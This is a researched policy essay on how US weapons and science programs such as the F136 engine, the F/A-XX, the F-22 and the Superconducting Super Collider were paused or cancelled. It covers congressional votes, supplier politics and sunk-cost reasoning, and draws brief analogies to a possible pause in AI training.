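The financial argument depended on whether competition would save more than the second engine would still cost. If the F136 needed another $3 billion and the government expected to spend $60 billion on F-35 engines, competition would have to cut engine prices by 5 percent to break even, before counting the expense of supporting two types. The $2.5 billion already spent was irrelevant to this calculation. But every year that Congress paid for development, less work remained, so the case for finishing the engine grew stronger even if starting it had been a mistake.

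In 2009 the White House threatened to veto a defense bill if money for the F136 engine would seriously disrupt the F-35 program, but Obama signed that year's bills with the money in them. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said in 2010 that he would recommend a veto if Congress funded the engine again. These threats were hard to believe because the engine was a small item in bills that paid for the entire military.

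### Why Congress gave up on the engine in 2011

For fiscal 2011, the House defense appropriations subcommittee proposed $450 million for the engine, while the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress had not passed a defense budget when the fiscal year began, so stopgap laws kept the work going for several more months.

On February 16, 2011, the House voted 233 to 198 to remove the engine's funding. Nine months earlier it had voted 231 to 193 to keep the program. The final spending law contained no money for the F136, and the Pentagon terminated it in April.

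Between those two votes, Republicans won control of the House in the 2010 election, and many of their new members had promised to cut spending. By cutting the F136, they could reduce the defense budget without taking away anything the Pentagon had requested. The House voted against the engine even though the new speaker, John Boehner, represented an Ohio district near General Electric's engine headquarters.

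The F136 also lacked an advocate like the Marine Corps, which had told Congress that only the Osprey met its needs. The services buying the F-35 already had an engine for it. Local jobs gave members of Congress with General Electric or Rolls-Royce plants nearby a reason to fund the F136, but gave those with Pratt & Whitney plants a reason to end it. A program whose main competitor is another American company may therefore gain less political support from its suppliers than one whose cancellation would only remove work.

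Supporters then tried to make a later revival possible. In May 2011 the House passed a defense authorization bill that would have required the Pentagon to preserve the existing engines and tooling, and allowed the companies to continue research at their own expense. The Congressional Research Service notes that the same bill would have barred spending to improve the performance of the F-35's engine unless the Pentagon developed and bought that engine competitively. But House appropriators included no money for the F136.

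General Electric and Rolls-Royce announced on December 2, 2011, that they were ending development of the engine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* (2012). The government could store engines and tools cheaply, but to continue development the companies would have had to keep paying engineers to improve an engine that its main customer had spent five years trying to cancel.

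### The Pentagon puts the F/A-XX on hold

The F/A-XX will replace the Navy's carrier-based fighter, the F/A-18 Super Hornet. Congress provided $454 million for it in fiscal 2025, expecting the Navy to choose a manufacturer that March. The Navy eliminated Lockheed Martin, leaving Boeing and Northrop Grumman, but did not pick a winner. Congressional appropriators later complained, DefenseScoop reported, that the Pentagon had spent nearly all the money on contract extensions "with minimal demonstrated value to the program".

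In the same month, the Air Force chose Boeing to build its new fighter, the F-47. US officials feared that American industry could not develop two advanced stealth fighters at once, according to TWZ's *Pentagon “All In” On Air Force’s F-47, Puts Navy’s F/A-XX On Ice*. DefenseScoop (2025) quoted a senior defense official as saying that holding back the Navy's fighter would prevent "over-subscription" of qualified engineers and let the Navy draw on work done for the F-47. Some officials wanted a delay of up to three years.

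The budget requests reflected that preference. The table compares them with what Congress provided.

| Fiscal year | Request for the F-47 | Request for the F/A-XX | What Congress provided for the F/A-XX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.5 billion | $74 million | About $900 million, plus $750 million in a separate 2025 law |
| 2027 | About $5 billion | $140 million | Not settled by late November 2026 |

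The $74 million would have let the Navy finish its design work but go no further, according to TWZ's *Navy Puts Gutted F/A-XX Next Generation Fighter Program In Wishlist To Congress*. The Pentagon also asked Congress to move $500 million intended for the Navy's fighter to the F-47. House appropriators wrote in a draft report that they were "dismayed" by the delay, as Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Prod US Navy to Launch New Stealth Fighter Program* (2025) reports.

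Each year the military services must send Congress a list of priorities that did not fit into the president's budget, which gave the Navy a formal way to appeal. In July 2025 the Navy used its list to ask for $1.4 billion for the fighter and told lawmakers that the money would enable it to award the contract, according to documents obtained by Breaking Defense (2025). The list let the Navy put its disagreement in writing, whereas Marine commandants had defended the Osprey mostly by answering questions at hearings.

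Congress responded with $750 million in the 2025 tax and spending law. It added close to $1 billion in the fiscal 2026 appropriation, according to Defense Daily's *Appropriators Direct F/A-XX EMD Contract Award*. The EurAsian Times' *Congress Boosts U.S. Navy’s F/A-XX Funding 12X To $900M* (2026) puts that figure at $900 million. Reuters' *US Navy’s next-generation fighter decision to be unveiled soon, sources say* (Stone, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for that year, but this is exactly the amount the Navy had requested on its list, so Reuters may have confused the request with the appropriation.

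### How capacity became an argument for both sides

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget again requested far more for the F-47 than for the F/A-XX. But in April 2026 the Navy promised to choose a manufacturer by August. Aviation Week noted that the Navy had not explained how it would pay for the program, and that the Pentagon still had concerns about industrial capacity. Northrop Grumman insisted it could handle the work.

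House appropriators made the opposite argument in June 2026, warning that further delay would degrade the industrial base (Bloomberg Government, *Navy Warplane Delays Hurt Defense Industry, Top Lawmakers Say*, 2026). Both arguments could be right. Starting a second fighter makes engineers scarcer in the next few years, but a company that waits too long for work may lose the engineers it will need later. The appropriators' concern applied most strongly to Northrop, because Boeing's designers already had the F-47 to work on.

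On September 29, 2026, the Navy nevertheless gave Boeing the $20 billion contract for full-scale development. Simkins (2026) writes in *US Navy selects Boeing to build next-generation F/A-XX fighter* that this all but guaranteed Boeing a monopoly on the new generation of US fighters. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, called the aircraft "a crucial, non-negotiable investment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Boeing beats Northrop to build the US Navy's $20bn F/A-XX fighter*). The Pentagon had requested only $140 million for it that spring.

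The choice is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's fear of overloading engineers. Lake (2026) explains in *Why was the US Navy's F/A-XX programme awarded to Boeing?* that many observers had assumed industrial concerns would favor Northrop once Boeing had the F-47. Boeing has also struggled with an Air Force trainer, a tanker and the new presidential aircraft. The company says its new facilities can build several products, and sharing work with the F-47 might reduce the number of engineers it needs. Even so, giving both fighters to one company was risky if a shortage of engineers had been the main reason for the delay.

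### The F/A-XX at the end of 2026

The contract has made the F/A-XX harder to stop, but the program still depends on Congress for money. The fiscal 2027 request was $140 million, less than 1 percent of the contract's value. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. defense budget prioritizes F-47 fighter with $5 billion request* reports that $72 million of that depended on a proposed reconciliation bill, a type of budget legislation that the Senate can pass by a simple majority.

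In November 2026 Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen". Senate appropriators proposed adding to the regular defense budget nearly $69 billion that the White House had sought through that bill, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). They released their plan seven weeks after the fiscal year began.

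The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that continuing resolutions, which are stopgap funding laws, extend annual appropriations but not programs funded through reconciliation. A fighter that relies on a one-time reconciliation law may therefore run out of money during a budget deadlock.

### Pauses that leave research running

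Carter's halt was easier to accept than a complete shutdown because opponents of the B-1 avoided most of a $24 billion purchase, while supporters kept an aircraft that a later president could order. The Pentagon's plan for the F/A-XX would similarly have stopped full development but kept the design work. When the Navy was ready to choose, two companies were still competing for the contract.

Development of the F136, the F-35's second engine, ended within months of losing all its funding, even though its supporters wanted to save the engines and tools. Comparing it with the other two programs doesn't isolate the effect of research funding, because Reagan wanted the B-1 and the Navy wanted the F/A-XX, while the F136 had no comparable backer inside the government. An intact team makes a program quicker and cheaper to revive, but revival still depends on someone with power wanting what the team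 can build.

Whether research should continue during a halt depends on the halt's purpose. If leaders intend to resume the program, continued research reduces what they lose by stopping and makes their promise to restart more believable. If they want to end the program for good, continued research gives the next administration an easy way to reverse the decision, as Reagan did after Carter cancelled the B-1.

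An AI pause that stopped large training runs but let companies keep their researchers would probably meet less resistance for the same reasons. But those researchers would keep finding ways to train a given model with fewer chips, whereas the B-1's four years of flight tests did not make a fleet of bombers cheap. Once the pause ended, companies could use the chips this freed to train more capable models, so progress might jump instead of resuming where it had stopped.

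## The F-22 fighter's end in 2009 and the research on contracts and votes

The F-22 Raptor, an Air Force stealth fighter, had suppliers in about as many states as the V-22 Osprey did, and its supporters said that 95,000 jobs depended on it. Congress nevertheless agreed in 2009 to stop buying it after 187 aircraft. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had advantages in that fight that Dick Cheney had lacked against the Osprey. Researchers can also use the deciding Senate vote to compare senators whose states had a lot of F-22 work with those whose states had little or none.

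### What the 95,000 jobs were

The Air Force started the F-22 program in the early 1980s to defeat the fighters it expected the Soviet Union to build. It planned to buy about 750, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2009). In December 2004, long after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Pentagon settled on 183. Congress later paid for four more.

Gertler (2009), in *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program*, describes a map from Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, showing roughly 1,040 suppliers in 44 states. Lockheed counted 8,800 jobs at its own plants, Boeing and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. It used its purchase orders to estimate another 16,200 at suppliers, for a total of 25,000. It then multiplied that total by 2.8 to estimate that the program supported another 70,000 jobs elsewhere in the economy.

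Fewer than one in ten of the 95,000 jobs were at the companies that built the aircraft and its engines. The supplier jobs averaged about 16 per company and fewer than 400 per state. Lockheed's program manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the big clusters were in Texas, Georgia, Missouri, Washington and California.

In January 2009, 191 House members signed a letter asking Barack Obama, the new president, to keep building the F-22. Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April that he would end production. The Senate Armed Services Committee then added $1.75 billion for seven more aircraft, in a vote described in the Congressional Record as very close. House appropriators proposed $369 million toward another dozen, according to The Washington Times (2009).

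### How Gates won

Gates was keeping to an existing plan. Since 2004 the Pentagon's budgets had shown fiscal 2009 as the last year of F-22 purchases, so production would end unless Congress added money. The Air Force would also keep the F-22s it already had, whereas Cheney would have left the Marines with no Ospreys.

In June 2008 Gates had also forced out the Air Force's civilian secretary, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley. The official reason was poor control of nuclear weapons, but both men had pressed for far more F-22s than Gates wanted. Their successors wrote to the Senate that they did not recommend buying more.

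Other Air Force officers disagreed. General John Corley, who commanded the service's combat aircraft in the United States, wrote that a fleet of 187 F-22s put the national military strategy at "high risk". He wanted 381 and thought that about 250 would reduce the risk to moderate. Senator Saxby Chambliss of Georgia, where Lockheed assembled the fighter, said the new chief of staff had testified that the Air Force needed 243 but could not afford them. Even so, senators who wanted to end production could quote the Air Force's leaders, whereas the Marines' leaders had defended the Osprey.

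Obama promised to veto the defense bill if it paid for more F-22s. WBUR (2009), a Boston radio station, reported that it would have been the first veto of his presidency. Gates, Vice President Joe Biden and the White House chief of staff all lobbied senators. Chambliss said he had seen nothing like it in nearly 15 years in Congress. Mother Jones' *Senate Votes Down the F-22* names John Kerry of Massachusetts as a key swing vote. Many people had expected him to support the aircraft, but he voted to end production.

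As with the F-35's second engine, the disputed money was a tiny part of the bill. Christopher Dodd of Connecticut put it at about 0.2 percent of the $680 billion. But Obama had left himself little room to back down, because his veto threat covered any additional F-22 and, unlike the one over the engine, had no conditions.

The committee had also made the F-22 money easier to attack by taking it from other military accounts. Carl Levin and John McCain's amendment to remove the money would restore $400 million for military personnel and $350 million for Army operations, among other items. Senators were therefore choosing between seven fighters and spending that the Pentagon had requested during two wars in which the F-22 had not flown.

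Both sides also cited the roughly $65 billion already spent on the program. Dodd presented it as an investment in a superior aircraft, while Gates saw it as a reason for skepticism. Chambliss put the price of each new F-22 at $140 million, although seven for $1.75 billion comes to $250 million each.

### Why Lockheed stayed out of the final vote

Lockheed advertised heavily for the F-22 early in 2009, but soon after Gates's April announcement it decided to support his priorities. It "barely lifted a finger" before the Senate vote, according to the Lexington Institute's *Lockheed Lobbyists Bystanders in F-22 Vote* (2009). Lockheed was also the main contractor for the F-35, and Gates had promised to protect all 2,443 that the Pentagon planned to buy. The Lexington Institute, a think tank, receives money from defense contractors, so it may have had good access to Lockheed's thinking and some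 reason to present the company as cooperative.

Replacement work can divide a program's supporters because they support the program for different reasons. Lockheed wanted revenue, which the F-35 could provide. Georgia's senators wanted to keep work in Georgia, but Lockheed assembled the F-35 in Texas. Officers such as Corley wanted a fighter built mainly for air combat, and the F-35 was a weaker substitute in that role. By protecting the F-35, Gates satisfied Lockheed, which had the best-organized lobbyists, but not the senators or the officers.

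Pratt & Whitney made engines for both the F-22 and the F-35, but Dodd warned that its output of military engines would fall from 194 in 2010 to 130 in 2011, because F-35 production would not reach its full rate until 2014, and that skilled workers might leave before then. Levin answered with the Pentagon's plan to buy 30 F-35s in fiscal 2010, 70 in 2011 and 109 in 2012.

Levin and Dodd disagreed partly because Levin counted aircraft ordered and Dodd counted engines built. An engine leaves the factory 20 to 24 months after the government pays for it. Both men could be right, because orders could rise quickly while some workers still lost their jobs.

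A government that wanted to pause AI training could offer companies a similar exchange, such as a guaranteed right to keep selling access to their existing models. Lockheed's example suggests that a company may accept if the protected business is large enough. It is weaker evidence that employees or towns that depend on the halted work would accept.

### How senators from supplier states voted

On July 21, 2009, the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove the F-22 funding. Council for a Livable World's *The F-22 Vote* (2009) identifies California, Connecticut, Georgia, Texas and Washington as the states with most of the production. The table combines that list with Gertler's list of supplier states and the roll call published by Daily Kos.

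| Senators from | Voted to end production | Voted to continue |
|---|---|---|
| The five main production states | 0 | 10 |
| The other 39 states with suppliers | 52 | 24 |
| The six states without suppliers | 6 | 6 |

Having a few suppliers in a state did not visibly win votes for the F-22. Senators from the 39 states with smaller shares of the work were more likely to vote against it than the 12 senators from states with none, although 12 is too few for the difference to mean much. Both senators from Missouri, one of the clusters that Lockheed's manager had named, voted to end production.

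All ten senators from the five main production states voted to continue production, including six who sat with the Democrats. Elsewhere, 83 percent of Democrats and 42 percent of Republicans voted to end it. If the ten had voted in the same proportions as their party colleagues elsewhere, three or four would have supported the F-22, so heavy local production may have gained it six or seven votes. This is a rough estimate, since the ten may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Even with those votes, supporters fell about ten short.

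In eight of the supplier states, the two senators voted on opposite sides. Each pair represented the same companies and workers, so the contracts cannot explain why they disagreed. In five of those states (Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska and North Carolina), the Republican voted to continue and the Democrat voted to stop.

The final spending law, signed in December, included no money for more F-22s and took back $383 million that Congress had provided for parts. By 2013 the Air Force had closed the Georgia assembly line and put its tools in storage, according to Gertler's *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (2013).

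### The cargo plane that survived the same year

The F-22 was one of eight major programs that Gates tried to end in his 2009 budget. Six ended, according to *2010 Weapons Winners and Losers*, a review by Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against government waste. The two that survived were the F-35's second engine, which Congress dropped two years later, and the C-17, a Boeing cargo plane. The Pentagon said the 205 C-17s it had bought were enough, but Congress added ten more for $2.5 billion.

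The C-17 reportedly had suppliers in 44 states, the same number as the F-22. Another of the eight programs, the Army's Future Combat Systems, had more than 250 subcontractors in 41 states and 220 congressional districts, yet Gates cut its armored vehicles. The number of supplier states therefore does not distinguish the programs that survived in 2009 from those that ended.

Later that year the Senate voted 68 to 30 against an amendment, backed by McCain, to remove the C-17s that Obama had not requested (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 312*). Only 15 Democrats voted for it, whereas 42 had voted to end the F-22. The president's personal effort on the F-22 likely explains part of the difference. Taxpayers for Common Sense emphasizes how hard Gates fought for that cut, and also credits the F-35 money with softening Lockheed's loss.

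The review also gives champions in Congress a large role in whether programs survived. It found none for a failed communications satellite or for a rescue helicopter that had not yet created jobs. But the review assessed these influences after the programs' fates were known, and eight cases are too few to separate their effects. The satellite, for example, was years late and well over budget, which would have put off possible champions.

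### Is the spreading deliberate?

Franklin Spinney, a former Pentagon analyst, has made the best-known argument that officials spread subcontracts around the country to protect weapons programs from Congress. In a passage quoted in *Business as Usual Building a New Bomber*, by the watchdog group POGO, he writes that they first make the weapons too complex and then distribute the work. In doing so they "deliberately magnify the power of these forces to punish Congress" if it tries to cancel a program. POGO applies the idea to the B-21 bomber. After the Air Force named seven of the bomber's suppliers, POGO matched them with members of the armed services and appropriations committees.

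The matches are weak evidence of intent. Those committees have so many members that choosing suppliers purely for their skills would also produce many matches. There is clearer evidence that companies use the spread of suppliers politically once it exists. Lockheed gave out a map of F-22 suppliers, and its program manager promoted the fighter as an economic stimulus during a recession.

Production of complex products also spreads across the country without political help. Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf (2017) note in *The Arsenal of Democracy* that the American automobile industry was already in 44 states and 1,375 cities in the early 1940s. They examined why some states received more of the $196 billion in military supply contracts that the government awarded during the Second World War. A state's manufacturing capacity before the war explained more than 60 percent of the variation. A state's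 importance to the 1944 presidential election explained little or nothing, and seats on the military and appropriations committees had no significant effect.

The war may be a poor guide to ordinary procurement. The government needed weapons urgently, business executives ran the agencies that placed the orders, and using an existing factory was usually quicker than building one. A company developing a fighter over 20 years has more time to choose suppliers for political reasons. The study does show, however, that contracts in nearly every state are not enough to prove that anyone spread them deliberately.

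If companies do choose suppliers partly for politics, the government may pay more. In *How Does the Political Nature of the Defense Acquisition Process Affect Cost*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Gounatidis (2006) studied 193 weapons programs from 1970 to 2002 and found that cost overruns were larger when the defense industry was more dispersed across the country. Much else in the industry changed over those three decades, so the result doesn't establish that dispersion caused the overruns.

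The F-22 case gives less support to Spinney's argument that spreading contracts makes programs almost impossible to cancel. He could fairly answer that ending production took a popular defense secretary, a veto threat and a replacement program, even though the Pentagon had planned for years to stop buying the aircraft. Broad support in Congress may have made the F-22 harder to cancel without guaranteeing its survival. But the Senate vote suggests that most of the local pressure came from a few states with large plants.

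### Studies of votes on weapons

By 1990 political scientists had tried several times to show that contracts change votes, with little success. In a 1985 study of Senate votes on the B-1 bomber, Richard Fleisher found that ideology influenced senators more than the economic benefits their states would receive. In 1990 James Lindsay found that policy views also predicted congressional votes on strategic weapons, which include nuclear missiles and bombers, better than local economic interests did.

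Local interests seem to matter more for military bases. The Independent Institute, a libertarian research group, summarizes a study by Charlotte Twight in its book *Arms, Politics, and the Economy*. The study documents how members of Congress protected bases that the Pentagon wanted to close and stopped all major closures between 1977 and 1987. A base employs many people in one place, and closing it rarely raises a question of national strategy, so a member can defend it without contradicting any wider belief. A weapon that provides a few dozen jobs in each of many districts gives most members much less reason to set their beliefs aside.

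Kenneth Mayer, who published *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* in 1991, also contributed to the Independent Institute's book. He found political influence on subcontracts, which a study that counts only main contracts would miss. Members of Congress cannot easily decide which company builds a fighter, but they have more say over who supplies its parts. Subcontractors receive about half of all military business.

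Later researchers questioned whether earlier ones had defined economic interest too narrowly. *Economic Interests and Congressional Voting on Security Issues* argues that voters have an economic stake in the broader goals of security policy, not just in weapons sales. It also points out that the effect of ideology on defense votes has changed greatly over time, and it tests both ideas on important Senate votes from 1947 to 2000. A result from the polarized votes of the 1980s may therefore not hold for the 1950s.

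Rebecca Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* (2014) considers how much a place depends on military work as well as how much money it receives. She argues that the Second World War and its aftermath left many rural and semirural areas reliant on defense jobs, which gave their representatives a strong reason to support military spending whatever the threat. A factory with 500 workers matters far more in a small town than in Los Angeles. Her argument would help explain why the number of supplier states predicts so little.

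Voters' opinions may also affect defense votes directly. In *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, Bartels (1991) compared House votes in the first year of Ronald Reagan's military buildup with each district's opinion of defense spending during the 1980 campaign. He estimated that public demand added almost $17 billion, or about 10 percent, to the Pentagon's 1982 budget. A representative may vote for a bomber because constituents favor defense spending, even if none of the bomber's parts come from the district.

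### Which comes first, the contract or the supporter?

A state with many defense contracts often has senators who support defense spending, but the contracts may not be the cause. A company may choose suppliers in states whose senators already favor its program. The state's voters may favor a strong military for other reasons, such as because many of them are veterans. Or a politician who wants to help a local shipyard may seek a seat on the armed services committee and then bring in more work.

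Carsey and Rundquist (1999), in *The Reciprocal Relationship between State Defense Interest and Committee Representation in Congress*, tried to separate cause from effect. Using data on all 50 states from 1963 to 1989, they tested whether committee seats predicted later contracts and whether contracts predicted later committee seats. Each predicted the other to a substantial degree.

Rundquist and Carsey's *Congress and Defense Spending* (2002) extended this research to 1995. It also reports that ten states had received 75 percent of defense contracts and spending since the Second World War. A weapon can have suppliers in 44 states while most of the money goes to a few of them.

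Their research explains who gets contracts and committee seats, but doesn't show that a contract changes a vote on a particular weapon. Even the effect of committee seats depends on how researchers measure the money. *Spending vs Funding in Budget Research* reports no link between committee positions and who benefits in standard spending data, but strong political influence in the military construction money that Congress appropriated. Congress controls appropriations more directly than it controls when and where agencies later spend the money.

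Ideology is also hard to measure independently. The Independent Institute notes that researchers usually score it from a member's other votes. If a senator from a shipbuilding state votes for every defense bill to protect local jobs, the senator will probably be scored as conservative. A study that uses this score may then attribute those votes to ideology and understate the influence of contracts.

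Companies' choices about where to place work can bias the results in either direction. If companies reward loyal supporters, contracts will appear to win votes the companies would have had anyway. If they instead place work in the states or districts of undecided members, the contracts may change votes even though those members still look less loyal than others. When a program has suppliers nearly everywhere, researchers also have few members without suppliers to use as a comparison. For the F-22, there were only 12 such senators.

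Local influence may be hard to detect in floor votes. In *The Phantom Menace*, a study of missile defense in the 1990s, Jarvis (2001) argues that party and ideology dominate public votes because opponents can use a vote against a member at the next election. Less visible actions, such as cosponsoring a minor bill, leave more room for other motives. Jarvis, who had worked in the House, adds that members of its armed services committee submitted private lists of projects they wanted, sorted into district, state and national interests.

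## The Superconducting Super Collider and the force of money already spent

Congress ended the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, after about $2 billion had gone into it. The collider never ran, whereas the Air Force kept the F-22s it had paid for when Congress stopped buying more. The collider also lost support as spending on it grew. It won a House vote by more than three to one in 1989 and lost one by almost two to one in 1993. If sunk costs protect programs, it should have become harder to cancel each year.

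### A price that kept rising

The Super Collider was a particle accelerator for basic research. Magnets would have steered two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile underground ring near Waxahachie, Texas. The beams would have collided with about 20 times the energy of the best American machine. Physicists hoped to find the Higgs boson, a predicted particle that would help explain why other particles have mass. The historian Kevles writes in *Good-bye to the SSC* that they also wanted to regain the lead from CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva.

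Ronald Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987, when the Energy Department put the cost at $4.4 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that adjusting for inflation raised this to $5.9 billion. In 1989 a senior department official promised to build the collider for that amount "or we are not going to build it at all", according to the American Institute of Physics review *Looking Back* (1993). The official estimate reached $8.25 billion in January 1991, and the Los Angeles Times found that an internal estimate a few months earlier had been $11.8 billion.

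In June 1993 a GAO official told Congress that the collider's total cost would exceed $11 billion. His testimony, *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (Rezendes, 1993), added $1.2 billion for items the department had left out, such as parts of the detectors, and at least $1.6 billion for delay. The delay came from Bill Clinton's first budget, which proposed spending less each year and finishing three years later. The collider laboratory had calculated that it could never finish the project with federal funding capped at $550 million a year, because overhead and inflation would consume most of the money after 2000. Slower production had helped the Osprey survive, but slowing the collider raised its total cost, which was already its critics' main complaint.

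By the fall of 1993 the federal government had put in about $1.6 billion and Texas about $500 million. Although construction had advanced, finishing would take about $9 billion more, which exceeded the department's 1991 estimate for the entire machine.

### How the House turned against it

| Vote | To cut or end funding | To keep funding | Estimated total cost at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, June 1989 | 92 | 331 | $5.9 billion |
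| House, June 1992 | 232 | 181 | $8.25 billion |
| Senate, August 1992 | 32 | 62 | $8.25 billion |
| House, June 1993 | 280 | 150 | Over $11 billion |
| Senate, September 1993 | 42 | 57 | Over $11 billion |
| House, October 1993 | 282 | 143 | Over $11 billion |

The 1989 count comes from Riordan (2016), by a physicist who co-wrote a history of the project. Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 262* records 141 votes for the collider in June 1993, but Kevles and the American Institute of Physics both report 150.

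The 1992 House vote surprised both sides. A few days earlier, opponents had counted fewer than 200 votes, according to AIP's *Victim of House Budget Balancing War, SSC Now Faces Uncertain Fate* (1992). But a constitutional amendment to require a balanced budget had just failed by nine votes, and the collider was the most conspicuous item in the next spending bill. Joe Barton, the Republican whose district included the site, had helped lead the campaign for the amendment. He said his colleagues "wanted a budget scalp they could take home". A 1990 budget law had also capped this category of spending, so money for the collider left less for other programs.

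The Senate rescued the project in 1992 and tried to again the next year. Its main defender was J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote the energy spending bill. Kevles notes that Johnston had opposed the collider until General Dynamics committed to making magnets at a large factory in his state.

In 1993 the collider's supporters kept House critics out of the negotiations between the two chambers, then produced a bill with the full $640 million the president had requested. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who helped lead the opposition, asked House members whether they would "be sabotaged by a small group of appropriations conferees". Dick Cheney's refusal to spend money on the Osprey had similarly angered Congress, but that anger helped the Osprey.

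The House rejected the bill on October 19, when the Energy Department had only about a day of stopgap funding left for the collider, according to AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993). The project needed new money every year, so a House majority could end it even if the Senate wanted to continue. Johnston gave up two days later. Congress still provided the $640 million, but only for an orderly shutdown that included up to 90 days of termination pay for workers, according to AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993).

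### Why its supporters lost

The collider's spending reached most states but was heavily concentrated in a few. Supporters counted about 20,000 contracts with businesses in most of the country, and scientists in roughly 30 states had research grants. But Kevles found that the vast majority of the procurement money went to Massachusetts, New York, Illinois, California and especially Texas. Jim Slattery, the Kansas Democrat who wrote the amendment to end the project, pointed out that most states would pay far more for the collider than they received.

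In *Issues that pushed the SSC's demise*, Riordan (2017) describes the House vote as a regional split rather than a partisan one, with northern industrial states resenting the money going to Texas and Louisiana. He includes Illinois among the resentful states, even though it was one of the five that received large contracts. Illinois already had Fermilab, the country's leading accelerator laboratory, and many scientists had wanted the collider there. Riordan and his co-authors estimate that building in Texas, without an existing laboratory, added about $2 billion to the cost. But he doubts that the Energy Department could have given such a large project to one state without letting the others compete.

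Resentment of Texas cannot explain the whole reversal, because the House voted for the project by a wide margin in 1989, seven months after the department had chosen the site. The project's cost, the limits on spending and its support in the White House all changed after that vote. George H. W. Bush, who called Texas home, made the collider a presidential priority. Clinton endorsed it, but Riordan calls his support lukewarm.

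Most of the promised foreign money didn't arrive either. The department was counting on $1.7 billion, but by December 1992 it had received about $15 million. Early in 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary circulated a draft letter for Clinton to send, asking Japan for $1 billion. White House aides advised against sending it, and the National Security Council worried that Japan would think the collider mattered more to the administration than aid to Russia. Riordan thinks a Japanese contribution might have kept the project alive. Kevles gives the missing money less weight, since Congress wanted foreign partners to pay but did not want to give them the jobs or the technology.

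Johnston blamed the 113 new House members, many of whom had promised voters to cut spending. They voted against the collider by 81 to 32 in October 1993, but returning members also opposed it, by 200 to 111 in Kevles's count. If the new members had voted in the same proportions as the returning ones, the collider would still have lost by about 120 votes.

After the June 1993 House vote, Science's *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat* reported on a poll of House members who had changed sides since 1992. Most said they still approved of the project but saw the vote as necessary to reduce the deficit. They had a reason to sound supportive when speaking to a scientific journal, but very few people in Congress argued that the research itself was bad. Even Boehlert called it good science that the country could not afford.

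The collider also lacked a supporter with a military need for it. The Energy Department paid for it, but no part of the government needed it to do its job, the way the Marines needed a replacement for their old helicopters. GAO reported that the collider would bring no direct benefit to national security. Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota said he would have continued funding it if the United States had been in a scientific competition with a power like the Soviet Union. Congress did not fear competition with CERN in the same way.

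Physicists were also divided over the project. Those who studied elementary particles made up about a tenth of the profession, and others feared for their own budgets. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solid materials, told Congress in 1989 that his field had produced far more economic value per dollar. Several former presidents of the physicists' professional society also opposed the project.

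In June 1993, the House voted to end the collider, and in the same week the space station survived by one vote. The station had many of the same problems, but the American Institute of Physics emphasizes that it supported more jobs, spread more widely. This is some evidence that spreading suppliers widely helps a project survive, though with a margin of one vote, almost any advantage could have decided the outcome.

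### When past spending should count

A project should continue only if the value of finishing it exceeds the remaining cost, including the cost of operating it once complete. Shutting down also costs money, so cancelling saves only the remaining cost minus the cost of shutting down.

Suppose a city has spent $300 million on a tunnel that needs another $600 million to finish and will be worth $500 million when it opens. Stopping would waste $300 million, as supporters warn, but finishing would mean paying $600 million for something worth $500 million. The city would then lose $400 million overall instead of $300 million.

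Now suppose the city carried on anyway and has spent $800 million of the $900 million total. It should finish, because another $100 million will buy a tunnel worth $500 million, and that would be true whether it had already spent $800 million or $8 million. Starting the project was still a mistake, and the city will lose $400 million overall, but stopping now would lose $800 million.

Finishing the Super Collider would have cost about $9 billion. GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) estimated that running it would cost another $380 million a year. Subtracting the $640 million for the shutdown, the cancellation saved a little over $8 billion in construction costs, part of which Texas and foreign governments might have paid. The Los Angeles Times (1993) quoted a claim that taxpayers had saved $10 billion, which was too high unless it included years of operating costs.

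No one could reliably estimate the value of the Super Collider's possible discoveries, but it depended partly on what other laboratories could do. In 1994 CERN was planning the Large Hadron Collider, a smaller machine that Kevles said had only a small chance of finding the Higgs boson. The Large Hadron Collider found the particle in 2012, running at about half its design energy. The Super Collider could have explored much higher energies, so it might have made other discoveries.

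The tunnel made the Texas project look closer to completion than it was. Workers had dug about 15 of the 54 miles, but more than 80 percent of the project remained to be built. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) shows that the magnets accounted for $2.04 billion of the 1991 estimate, and all the tunnels and buildings for only $1.07 billion. The ring needed about 10,000 magnets, and industry had not begun to mass-produce them.

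Past spending can still help predict future costs. The main construction contractor was 51 percent over budget for the work it had done, and department analysts projected that this contract alone would end $630 million over its $1.25 billion estimate. Department officials replied that such trends were unreliable so early in a project. But a history of overruns is a reason to distrust the next estimate, and that weakens the case for continuing.

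Some arguments that resemble the sunk-cost fallacy are sound. Norman Mineta of California told the House that "a failure to follow through" would damage the government's credibility with other countries and with scientists, according to AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993). Lost credibility is a future harm, so it should be considered in the decision. Mineta did not explain how large the harm would be or why it would outweigh $9 billion.

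### Experiments on sunk costs

Psychologists have found that people often let past spending influence their decisions when it should not. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer published experiments that became the standard reference on this effect. In one, they gave randomly chosen buyers of season tickets to a university theater an unexpected discount. During the first half of the season, people who had paid full price attended more plays than those who had paid less for the same tickets. The difference faded in the second half.

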